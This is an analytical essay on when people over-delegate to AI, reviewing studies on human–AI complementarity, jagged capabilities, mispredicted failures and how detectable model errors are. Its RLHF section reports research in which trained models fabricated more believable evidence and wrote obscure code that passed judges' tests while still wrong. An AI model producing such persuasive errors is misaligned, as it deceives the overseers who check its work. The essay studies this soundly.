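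The losses have apparently survived the change from mostly traditional AI to language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The confidence interval for that shortfall, 0.18 to 0.52, includes the older figure of 0.23, so there is no good evidence that the losses have grown.

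This strengthens the optimistic view for fixed tasks. As models improve, AI becomes better than the person at more of them, and on those tasks an organisation could get better results and save the cost of checking by leaving the person out, which people may find uncomfortable. But the organisation would have to know that the AI was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the new analysis came with a measurement of the AI working alone. If researchers running controlled experiments rarely take that measurement, most employers probably don't either.

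The averages also cover very different experiments. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI, because it uses whichever of the two scored higher alone, and any luck in the measurements helps that score. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their human audits of the automated pipeline were small.

Other work suggests that the losses depend on whether people can catch the errors the AI makes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examines medical settings. In four of them, including reading MRI scans and electrocardiograms, the AI was more accurate than unaided doctors and corrected some of their errors, but the combination didn't beat the AI alone because the doctors didn't correct the AI's errors. In one endoscopy setting, the combination did beat both the doctors and the AI working alone, even though one of the conditions that make this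 easier wasn't met. Vetoing the AI's most critical errors was enough in that setting.

People may also do badly in these experiments because they have little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of the studies gave participants no feedback on outcomes, and those that did showed somewhat better results from combining people with AI. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The evidence is only correlational, and it is least useful for jobs where nobody finds out for months whether an answer was right.

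### Will the weak spots last?

Whether over-delegation eventually disappears from fixed tasks depends on whether AI stays worse than people at some of them. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner argues that AI may keep some of its weak spots for a long time. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and coding, but there is no comparable signal for business strategy or event planning. Some tasks also depend on context that is hard to give a model. A programmer can paste in code, but a university finance manager has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception. Some organisations also face adversaries who try to trick their AI. Even advice that could be given over a video call sometimes depends on decades of hands-on laboratory work.

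Toner describes two reasons that people give for expecting the opposite: AI companies will build "drop-in remote workers" that can do anything a human remote worker can, and AI will automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner accepts that AI may one day be better than humans at most or all things, but argues that the order and timing matter. This seems right for delegation, because if an AI remains bad at a task for five years after people start trusting it with that task, five years of mistakes will have happened even if it then becomes good at the task.

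Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect jaggedness to last. They propose measuring it by converting a model's score on each task to standard deviations above or below the human average, capping extreme values, and calculating how spread out the results are. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.29 above and 0.47 above, and its index is 0.91. The drop points against their expectation, but they offer the example only as an illustration, and two tasks can't establish a trend. They also acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacks.

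Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know how the model compares with them in particular, and the index doesn't quite measure that. Gemini 3 Pro is above average at the puzzles, but a person one standard deviation above average would score 87% and should keep doing them by hand if accuracy is the priority.

The ARC tests offer support for both sides, because individual weak spots can evidently disappear fast, but people who look for new ones have so far kept finding them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, was solved by at least two members of the public. The best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by the end of 2025 scored 37.6%. Within months, ARC-AGI-3 had exposed another gap, and Astra then closed much of it in half a year.

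Old weaknesses may also return. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models had overcome. This is one reviewer's opinion, although he reports that most other feedback was negative too. If he is right, upgrading can make a task less safe to delegate, and a user who stopped checking because the old model was dependable could over-delegate by giving the new model the same work.

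## Do people know where a stronger model will fail?

To decide what to delegate, people have to guess how an AI will do on work they haven't given it. They usually guess from a few earlier tasks where they saw it succeed or fail. In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers can over-delegate even when they know exactly how reliable the AI is, but people can also over-delegate because they guess wrong.

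### Guessing from one answer

People use the answers they have seen a model give to predict how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. Users choose which tasks to give a model partly on this basis. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve hard calculus may give it all their mathematics, while a user of the first gives it only arithmetic. With 100 questions of each kind, the first user gets 100 right answers and none wrong, and the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is more capable, but it is less accurate on the questions it is given, and its user is worse off if a wrong answer does more harm than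 a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal is possible for any two such models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of choices produces the reversal, such as a user deliberately seeking out a model's failures, so it isn't evidence of how people actually choose.

The researchers ran a survey to find out. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, business and mathematics. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to cause them. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict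 whether people would revise their estimates. The predicted chance of a revision was higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

The researchers used BERT to estimate what people would believe, and compared these estimates with the real answers of eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nobody in the study delegated anything. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The columns of the table differ in how sure someone has to be before delegating. A person who requires 99% confidence treats a wrong answer as 99 times as important as a right one.

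| Model (size in billions of parameters) | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (13) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Mistral Instruct (7) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (7) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

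GPT-4 ranks first when right and wrong answers count equally, but last when mistakes count far more than right answers. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, which leads people to use the models on tasks where they fail.

The study is good evidence that people were no better at telling where the strongest model would fail than where weaker ones would, but poor evidence that using the strongest model on the same questions would have harmed them more. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. The score implies that people gave each model's wrong answers, from Alpaca's to GPT-4's, a little over a 60% chance of being right. The models differ by only one or two percentage points, which may be partly noise. The score also divides out the number of wrong answers. If Alpaca got 60 questions in 100 wrong and GPT-4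 got 20 (invented figures), people would trust each wrong answer about as much, but GPT-4 would give a third as many.

All eight models are now old, and a brief search found no replication with models from 2025 or 2026. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) hints that newer models could be easier to predict. It finds that more capable models act more consistently across settings, so a statistical model needs less information about each setting to predict them. But the statistical model predicts their decisions, not whether they get tasks right, and users don't have it.

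### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

People can safely assume that a student who solves a hard equation can also add fractions. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) shows that people make the same assumption about AI, a habit the paper calls human projection. The study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them, and it failed about a fifth of both the problems people find easy and the ones they find hard. The 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to solve about 90% of the problems that people find easiest and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

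Participants also judged the AI's ability from its answers as they would a person's. Success on a hard problem raised their expectations more than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy problem lowered them more than failure on a hard one.

A second experiment gave people much more to learn from. The 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. Half of the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the high-school problems. But when participants chose at the end who should do ten problems of each kind, many gave the AI both sets. The share was 34% when the AI had a name and a human-like presentation, and 15% when the experimenters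 presented it as a black box.

Giving the AI every problem here yields an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, only slightly fewer than the 14.4 from the best policy and more than the 10.1 from using no AI. The groups were also small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box reduced over-delegation as well, but people did not make the best choice more often, perhaps because many misjudged which problems people find hard.

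The mistake persists because of how people interpret the evidence. Someone who projects fully places humans and AI on a single scale of ability, so if the AI beats people at one kind of problem, they conclude that it must be better at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux show that such a person can settle on using AI for both kinds of problem or for neither, but never for only one. In an extension where the AI improves over time, this person adopts it too late, then gives it even the tasks that people still do better. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lead people to over-delegate easy ones, until the AI overtakes them on those as well.

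The experiments used an old model, and projection does less harm if a model's failures more closely match what people find hard. The ARC puzzles suggest that as late as March 2026, models' failures often didn't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against the same mistake, citing models that define a concept correctly and then fail to recognise examples of it.

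Some of these inferences make people too cautious. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly useful. The mistakes were equally unhelpful, but some were more understandable than others. Afterward, 49% of the parents who saw understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw bizarre ones. If developers remove bizarre mistakes faster than ordinary ones, trust could grow faster than accuracy, though the experiment didn't test this.

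People also let an AI's performance on one task affect how much they delegate to it on an unrelated one. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants had a rule of thumb for the easier crop and had to work out the harder one from experience. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated less of the easier one, even though the AI's predictions there were the best possible. When it made errors on the easier crop, they could end up delegating more of the harder one, which was the right decision. So when a new model improves on one task, people may also change how much they delegate on another where it hasn't improved, for better or worse.

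### Why average quality misleads

A user with no such habits would still have trouble, because one success may reveal little about the next task. Gans makes this precise. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the correct answer wanders randomly from each task to the next (a Brownian motion), so distant tasks have less in common. The AI knows the correct answer at randomly scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points. For a task that lies a fraction t of the way across a gap of length X, the expected squared error is

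error = X × t × (1 − t)

This is zero at either end of the gap, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

Users see only the AI's overall quality, which misleads them because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long span makes up 80% of the crossing, so the average span a walker experiences is 6.8 metres. When the points separating the gaps are scattered randomly, the average gap that users experience is exactly twice the average gap. A benchmark with one question per gap would therefore show half the error that users encounter.

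This depends on tasks being spread evenly along the line. In practice, people's questions tend to cluster around common topics, which training data probably cover best. Users who stay with ordinary work may therefore meet fewer gaps than the model implies, while those who try unusual work may meet more.

In this model, a larger AI has more points, so error falls or stays the same on every task. Doubling the density of points halves the average error. The long gaps stay just as long relative to the average gap, but the model's formulas don't imply that users remain as exposed as before. In the table below, calculated from those formulas, a perfect answer is worth 1 and not using the AI is worth 0. The first row is the density at which a user who can't see the gaps breaks even by delegating everything.

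| Density of known points | Average value of delegating everything | Average value of delegating only where it pays | Tasks where delegating is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even | 0 | 0.34 | 38% |
| Twice as high | 0.50 | 0.55 | 12% |
| Four times as high | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1% |

On a fixed workload, then, not knowing where the AI fails soon stops mattering. This user delegates nothing just below break-even, but just above it they delegate everything and make a mistake on 38% of tasks. With four times as many points, almost all of those mistakes disappear, even though the AI is just as jagged in relative terms.

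The results depend only on the density of points multiplied by the user's tolerance for error. If the density doubles and people respond by delegating work where errors do twice as much harm relative to the benefit, the results return to those in the first row, and knowing where the gaps are is as valuable as it was with the old AI. Gans doesn't model that response, and his theory gives no reason to expect people to raise the stakes by exactly that much.

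### Can users learn the boundary?

People do learn something from experience about where an AI fails. After 60 choices, 73% of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants in the black-box group chose the best policy, as did 55% of those with the human-like AI. But the experimenters had labelled the two kinds of problem by colour, and participants learned at once whether each answer was right. A manager who delegates market analyses has no such labels and may wait months for an outcome. Skill also helps. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, people who could beat a faulty AI on the easier crop delegated less of it. But on the harder crop, people delegated less when the AI erred, even if it was still more accurate than they were.

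How much experience would be enough? Gans describes a user who learns a map of the AI's reliability by checking its work, always testing next where they are least certain. Each check is informative about similar tasks and says little or nothing about distant ones. After t checks, for large t, the greatest remaining uncertainty anywhere on the map is at most about

4 × (noise in each check) × G(t) / t

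where G(t) is the most information that t checks could give. G grows faster when tasks differ in more ways, which makes learning slower. For a rough map (smoothness ½ in one of the families he considers), halving this limit takes four times as many checks if tasks vary along one dimension. If they vary along ten, it takes about 2,000 times as many. A clerk who processes one kind of form could plausibly learn where an AI fails, while a consultant who gives it a different problem each week probably couldn't.

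The formula puts an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains, so it gives a minimum pace of learning, not the maximum that Gans's term "speed limit" suggests. It is also optimistic, because it assumes people will deliberately give an AI the work they trust it with least, and few would.

Published reliability data could spare users some of this checking. Princeton's dashboard already lists how consistent and well calibrated different agents are, but an accountant can't learn from averages over two benchmarks whether an agent will misread a particular kind of contract. Gans suggests that evaluators sample tasks the way users encounter them, or adjust scores for uneven coverage. Developers could also anticipate users' mistakes. Vafa and colleagues' BERT model distinguished a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs from a pair that didn't 81% of the time. A developer could use such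 predictions to find questions where users will expect the model to succeed but it fails, then fix those failures or warn users about them. Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether warnings help.

It would be most convenient if the model warned the user beforehand that it was likely to fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. With each generation, Claude models became less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would solve, while Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at this prediction than several of the others. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, because a reasoning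 model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on an answer. If so, confidence will be high for some wrong answers too. Like the Princeton results on confidence after a task, this suggests that stated confidence helps users somewhat but can't yet show them where a model will fail.

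### What a new release does to that knowledge

After users learn where one model fails, they get a new one. Gans assumes that the new model is at least as good at every task, so whatever was safe to delegate stays safe. Users' old knowledge can then only make them too cautious. They keep avoiding tasks that the new model could do, and they don't find out because they never delegate them. Gans shows that users gain nothing from improvements on those tasks until they try delegating them. But when an improvement close to their usual work makes a task go better than expected, they become more willing to try similar ones.

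This predicts that people will delegate too little after a release, whereas the pessimistic view of better models requires that they delegate too much. The prediction could fail in two ways. The new model may be worse at some tasks, as one reviewer complained of GPT-6.2 Astra, and users would then rely on outdated knowledge of what it can do. Or users may hear that the new model is much better and expect more of it on every task. The survey by Vafa and colleagues couldn't detect this second reaction, because respondents didn't know which model they were judging. A brief search found no study that tracks users' beliefs through a change of model, so it is unclear how common either reaction is.

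A firm can protect itself against the first problem fairly cheaply by running every new model on a set of its own past tasks with known answers. But that set contains only work the firm has already delegated and checked. It can show whether the new model still reads invoices correctly, but it offers little guidance on whether the model can do an audit that the firm now wants to delegate too.

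## Are the errors of stronger models harder to notice?

A firm that delegates an audit to an AI that can't do it reliably may still avoid harm if somebody catches the mistakes. People who worry about better models often fail to separate the claim that stronger models make fewer errors from the claim that their remaining errors are harder to notice. In the cost formula, these claims mean that the error rate e falls while m, the chance that a check misses an error, rises, so the number of undetected errors can rise or fall.

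The chance of missing an error can also rise without any single error becoming harder to see. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 tasks, and a reviewer catches the 12 obvious ones but misses the 8 subtle ones. A better model then stops making 10 of the obvious errors and 2 of the subtle ones. The reviewer now misses 6 errors out of 8 instead of 8 out of 20, so m has gone from 40% to 75%, but there are fewer undetected errors than before. (These numbers are invented.)

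With the same workload and checks, a new model can leave more errors undetected only if it makes mistakes that the old one didn't, or makes the old mistakes in a less visible form. Two studies from 2024 found examples of each.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A refusal is a failure that anybody will notice. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined how refusals changed as developers made models larger and trained them to follow instructions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers worded each kind of task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

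The larger, instruction-trained models gave more correct answers. But they avoided far fewer questions than the untrained ones, and they gave more incorrect answers as a result. To see why this matters for delegation, suppose an old model gets 40 questions in 100 right, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one gets 60 right, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong. If users miss half of the wrong answers, undetected errors rise from 5 to about 18, even though the new model is much more capable. (These numbers are invented too.)

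Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, and found that they frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. At every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made some errors that people missed. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

The study is better evidence about how AI errors became less visible in the early 2020s than about what happens with each new model. Some of the "avoidance" by untrained models was text that didn't answer the question, and developers could only replace that with real answers once. The trend may even have reversed since, because the newer GPT-5 guessed less often than o3 in the comparison mentioned earlier.

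### Training a model to win approval

The same mistake can also become more convincing. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch.

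They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They used two alternative rewards for the answers, both learned from human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or ten minutes to check each program, which they could run on tests of their own. The judges didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

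The table shows how often they accepted wrong work, using only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

At these rates, a model would have to make 33% to 38% fewer errors after training just to keep the number of undetected errors the same, but RLHF barely improved correctness. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

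After training, the model's wrong answers had changed in ways that defeated common methods of checking. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so judges had to rely on their own tests instead of following the logic. In one case, an incorrect program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's incorrect program for the same problem before training had passed 58.3%, but it was easy to read and its error was easy to find.

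This is strong evidence that m can rise a lot, but it doesn't compare a weaker model with a stronger one, because the trained models were hardly any better at the tasks. m rose because of what the researchers rewarded. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Errors therefore needn't become harder to see as models improve. But as Toner noted, developers have no comparable signal for work like business strategy. If the result carries over to large models, the most convincing errors should appear in the kinds of work that people already find hardest to check. The experiment didn't test this inference.

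The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and three minutes isn't long to check a claim against a passage of that length. Each question had only two possible answers, so a judge who guessed at random would have been wrong half the time. With the first of the two rewards in the table, the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% afterward. Even before training, they did little better than chance, and someone with an hour and a professional reason to care might have done much better.

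### Misleading advice in intensive care

Relevant professional training doesn't always protect people, though. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did this without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

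The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies. With the AI's most accurate predictions, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. With its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse. Presumably, a 100% drop means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases at all, and a larger drop means that they were more worried about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. Adding notes that might have helped participants check the prediction made no significant difference.

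The AI's wrong predictions misled participants even about some routine patients whom nurses assessed correctly on their own, so in principle the nurses could have caught the mistakes. The researchers suggest that the predictions changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't think participants were making less effort or consciously leaving the decision to the AI.

Here m is high, but a better AI wouldn't necessarily do more harm. At the middle of each range, an accurate prediction helped by about 60% and a misleading one hurt by about 108%. An AI that gave two such accurate predictions for every misleading one would leave nurses roughly where they started, and a more accurate AI would help them on average. (Missing an emergency is much worse than a false alarm, so a hospital would want to weight the two differently.) The experiment compared good and bad predictions, not weak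 and strong models, and the AI was an early-warning tool, not a language model that argues for its conclusions. The researchers who reported these results also develop the testing method they used, and they refer to "experts" although almost all of the participants were students.

### Documents that change without warning

None of those experiments used a model from 2025 or later. The best evidence about the errors of recent models comes from *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The paper tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for editing documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

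Every task in it consists of an edit and its reverse. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one, sorted by date, in a fresh session. A perfect model would recover the original accounts, so the researchers can measure the damage without preparing a correct answer for each edit. They wrote a program for each domain that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference.

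The documents were real and 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the models also received related files they didn't need. Each document went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, usually with several kinds of edit. The table shows the average score for five of the models. The fourth column gives the score that would remain if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first, and the last column shows how many runs had at least one round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

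| | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | After 10, at a constant rate of loss | Runs with a sudden large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% | 38% |

GPT-5 Nano had the lowest score, 10.0%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it keeps at least 98% after ten round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python programming was the only domain where most models were ready (17 of 19).

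On this fixed workload, e clearly fell. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that the researchers tested came out 16 months apart, and the score rose from 14.7% to 71.5%. Whether the remaining damage is harder to see is less clear. Laban and colleagues report that weaker models mostly delete content, while the strongest ones mostly alter it. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are shares of very different totals, so it helps to convert them into amounts:

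| | Total lost | Deleted | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 points | 60–62 | 23–26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 points | 6–7 | 20–21 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have altered slightly less content than GPT-4o and deleted about a tenth as much, though these amounts are approximate because the shares come from only 38 of the domains. GPT-4o also left much less content to alter. It got more than 60% of the surviving content wrong, compared with just over 20% for Claude Opus 4.6. This resembles the example at the start of this section, where the new model mostly removed obvious errors. A user who noticed every deletion but no alterations would miss a larger share of the stronger model's damage, but not a larger amount.

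The contrast is also weaker when Laban and colleagues label individual failures by type. Deletion made up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's. By this count, alteration was the more common problem even for the weak model. Some of what they count as alteration, such as duplicated content or broken syntax, may be easy to spot.

The researchers also didn't show the documents to people. They suggest that users might notice deletions more easily because the document gets shorter, which is plausible when half of it disappears but not when one line is missing from a long list of payments. The closest they came to testing detection was asking GPT-5.4 to rate how well edited documents matched the originals. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the benchmark's own scores, but only 0.47 among documents within 20% of the original length. AI judges tended to overrate documents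 that looked right but contained serious errors. People may have the same difficulty, but they might also know things about their own accounts that a model doesn't.

A few sudden drops of at least 10 points accounted for over 80% of the total loss for every model, and better models had fewer such drops. This concentration could make errors easier to notice, since a reader is more likely to see that a third of a document is wrong than that one figure is. But a user who stops checking after a few successful edits may miss the bad one. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a large drop in the first round trip, and 38% had one by the tenth.

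### Do the errors compound?

Errors accumulate over long workflows, but on average the documents get worse at a decreasing rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first round trip and a total of 0.3 in the last two. If it had kept losing at its initial rate, it would have ended with about 72% instead of 80.9%, and every other model in the table also ended above its constant-rate figure. Laban and colleagues write that errors silently compound, but if each error made the next more likely, the rate of loss should increase.

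The experiment's design explains part of the slowdown. Most documents came with fewer than ten different edits, so the models had to repeat some, and repeated edits do less damage. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% after ten round trips with the same edit, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits would have produced larger losses.

Averaging over easy and hard documents also makes the loss slow down. Suppose half of the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% in every round trip. The average loss in the first round trip would be 3.2%, as it was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but about 76% would remain after ten, compared with 72% if every document lost 3.2% each time. So errors could still compound within some documents even when the average loss slows down, and there is direct evidence that they sometimes do. In a sample of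 edits from round trips that scored below 20%, about 8% were impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed or damaged the content they needed.

The claim that longer documents make errors snowball also needs care. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The effect of length therefore grew about fivefold while the number of round trips grew tenfold. The effect is still large. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those ten times as long.

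Even without compounding, a short trial can mislead users about how models will compare over a longer one. After one round trip, GPT-5 had kept 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 91.1%. After ten, GPT-5 had kept 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 64.1%.

### How far the document results apply

The models in the main experiment had to write out whole files again, whereas many people now use agents that can change one line without rewriting the rest. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading and writing files and running code, and all four did worse than they had without tools. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. But the researchers describe their setup as basic, and a better harness might reverse the result.

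The round trips are also artificial. Few people split their accounts into files only to merge them again, and most would look at a document at some point during 20 edits. A poor score doesn't show which half of the round trip went wrong, and a model can score well without doing the edit properly. In about one step in six, models carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the edit easier to undo and the score too high. The results also include no scores for people doing the same edits. They therefore show that the models damage documents, but not that giving models the work is over-delegation.

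Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a response to the attention an earlier paper had received, describes that paper as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. A brief search found no scores for models released after that paper. Scores had been rising fast, so current models probably do better, but nobody seems to have measured whether the damage they still do is harder to find. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) introduces a test closer to ordinary office work, in which an agent must make every requested change to a file while leaving protected content intact and the formulas working. It relies on automatic checks, so it doesn't measure what a person would notice either.

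### Are inconsistent errors easier to catch?

An error may be easier to find if the AI doesn't make it every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models are when they fail. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from mistakes a model makes consistently, and variance from results that change between attempts at the same task. Incoherence is measured as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction. Each model was usually run at least 30 times per question to estimate it. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, general knowledge and fixing software.

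Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, even though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend for the hardest questions noisy.

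Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, with 6 from bias and 4 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 5, with 2 from bias and 3 from variance. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, but the larger model has less of both kinds of error. The Qwen3 results follow this pattern on the hardest questions, where bias and variance both fell with size, and bias fell faster.

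Incoherence can help a user who runs the same task twice. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong, independently on each attempt. Both attempts will be wrong on only about 1% of questions. They will disagree on about 18% or slightly more, and a user who checks those carefully will miss an error on at most about 1% of questions. If the AI instead gives the same wrong answers to the same 10% of questions every time, comparing two attempts won't reveal any errors. Hägele and colleagues found the same difference when they averaged several answers from o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

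Asking a different model doesn't always expose consistent errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. A doctor who consulted two of them might take their agreement as confirmation.

A user who runs a task only once gets no such benefit, because an accidental mistake can read just as well as a consistent one, though Hägele and colleagues didn't test whether people notice the difference. A single trial can also hide an AI's inconsistency. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on automating medical assessments, and several that performed flawlessly in one run failed completely in another. Those failures were conspicuous, but a school whose only trial went well would have had no warning of them.

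Comparing attempts works best for short answers. Two market analyses can differ on every page and both be sound, so their differences are little help to a manager deciding which parts to check. When an agent acts on the world, it often can't make a fresh second attempt. If it has emailed a customer the wrong price, running it again may produce the right one, but the customer will already have the first email.

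## Does longer, less verifiable work cost more to check?

If a second attempt can't expose an AI's mistakes, somebody has to examine the work itself, and some work takes far less effort to examine than to do. Finding the two prime factors of a 200-digit number can take years of computing, but a computer can check a proposed answer instantly by multiplying the factors. A good test suite may run in minutes on a program that would take weeks to write. But checking a business strategy takes much of the same work as writing one. To know whether a consultant had picked the right brand in the Kleding case, a partner would have to read the spreadsheet and the interviews and think the problem through, which is most of what the consultant did.

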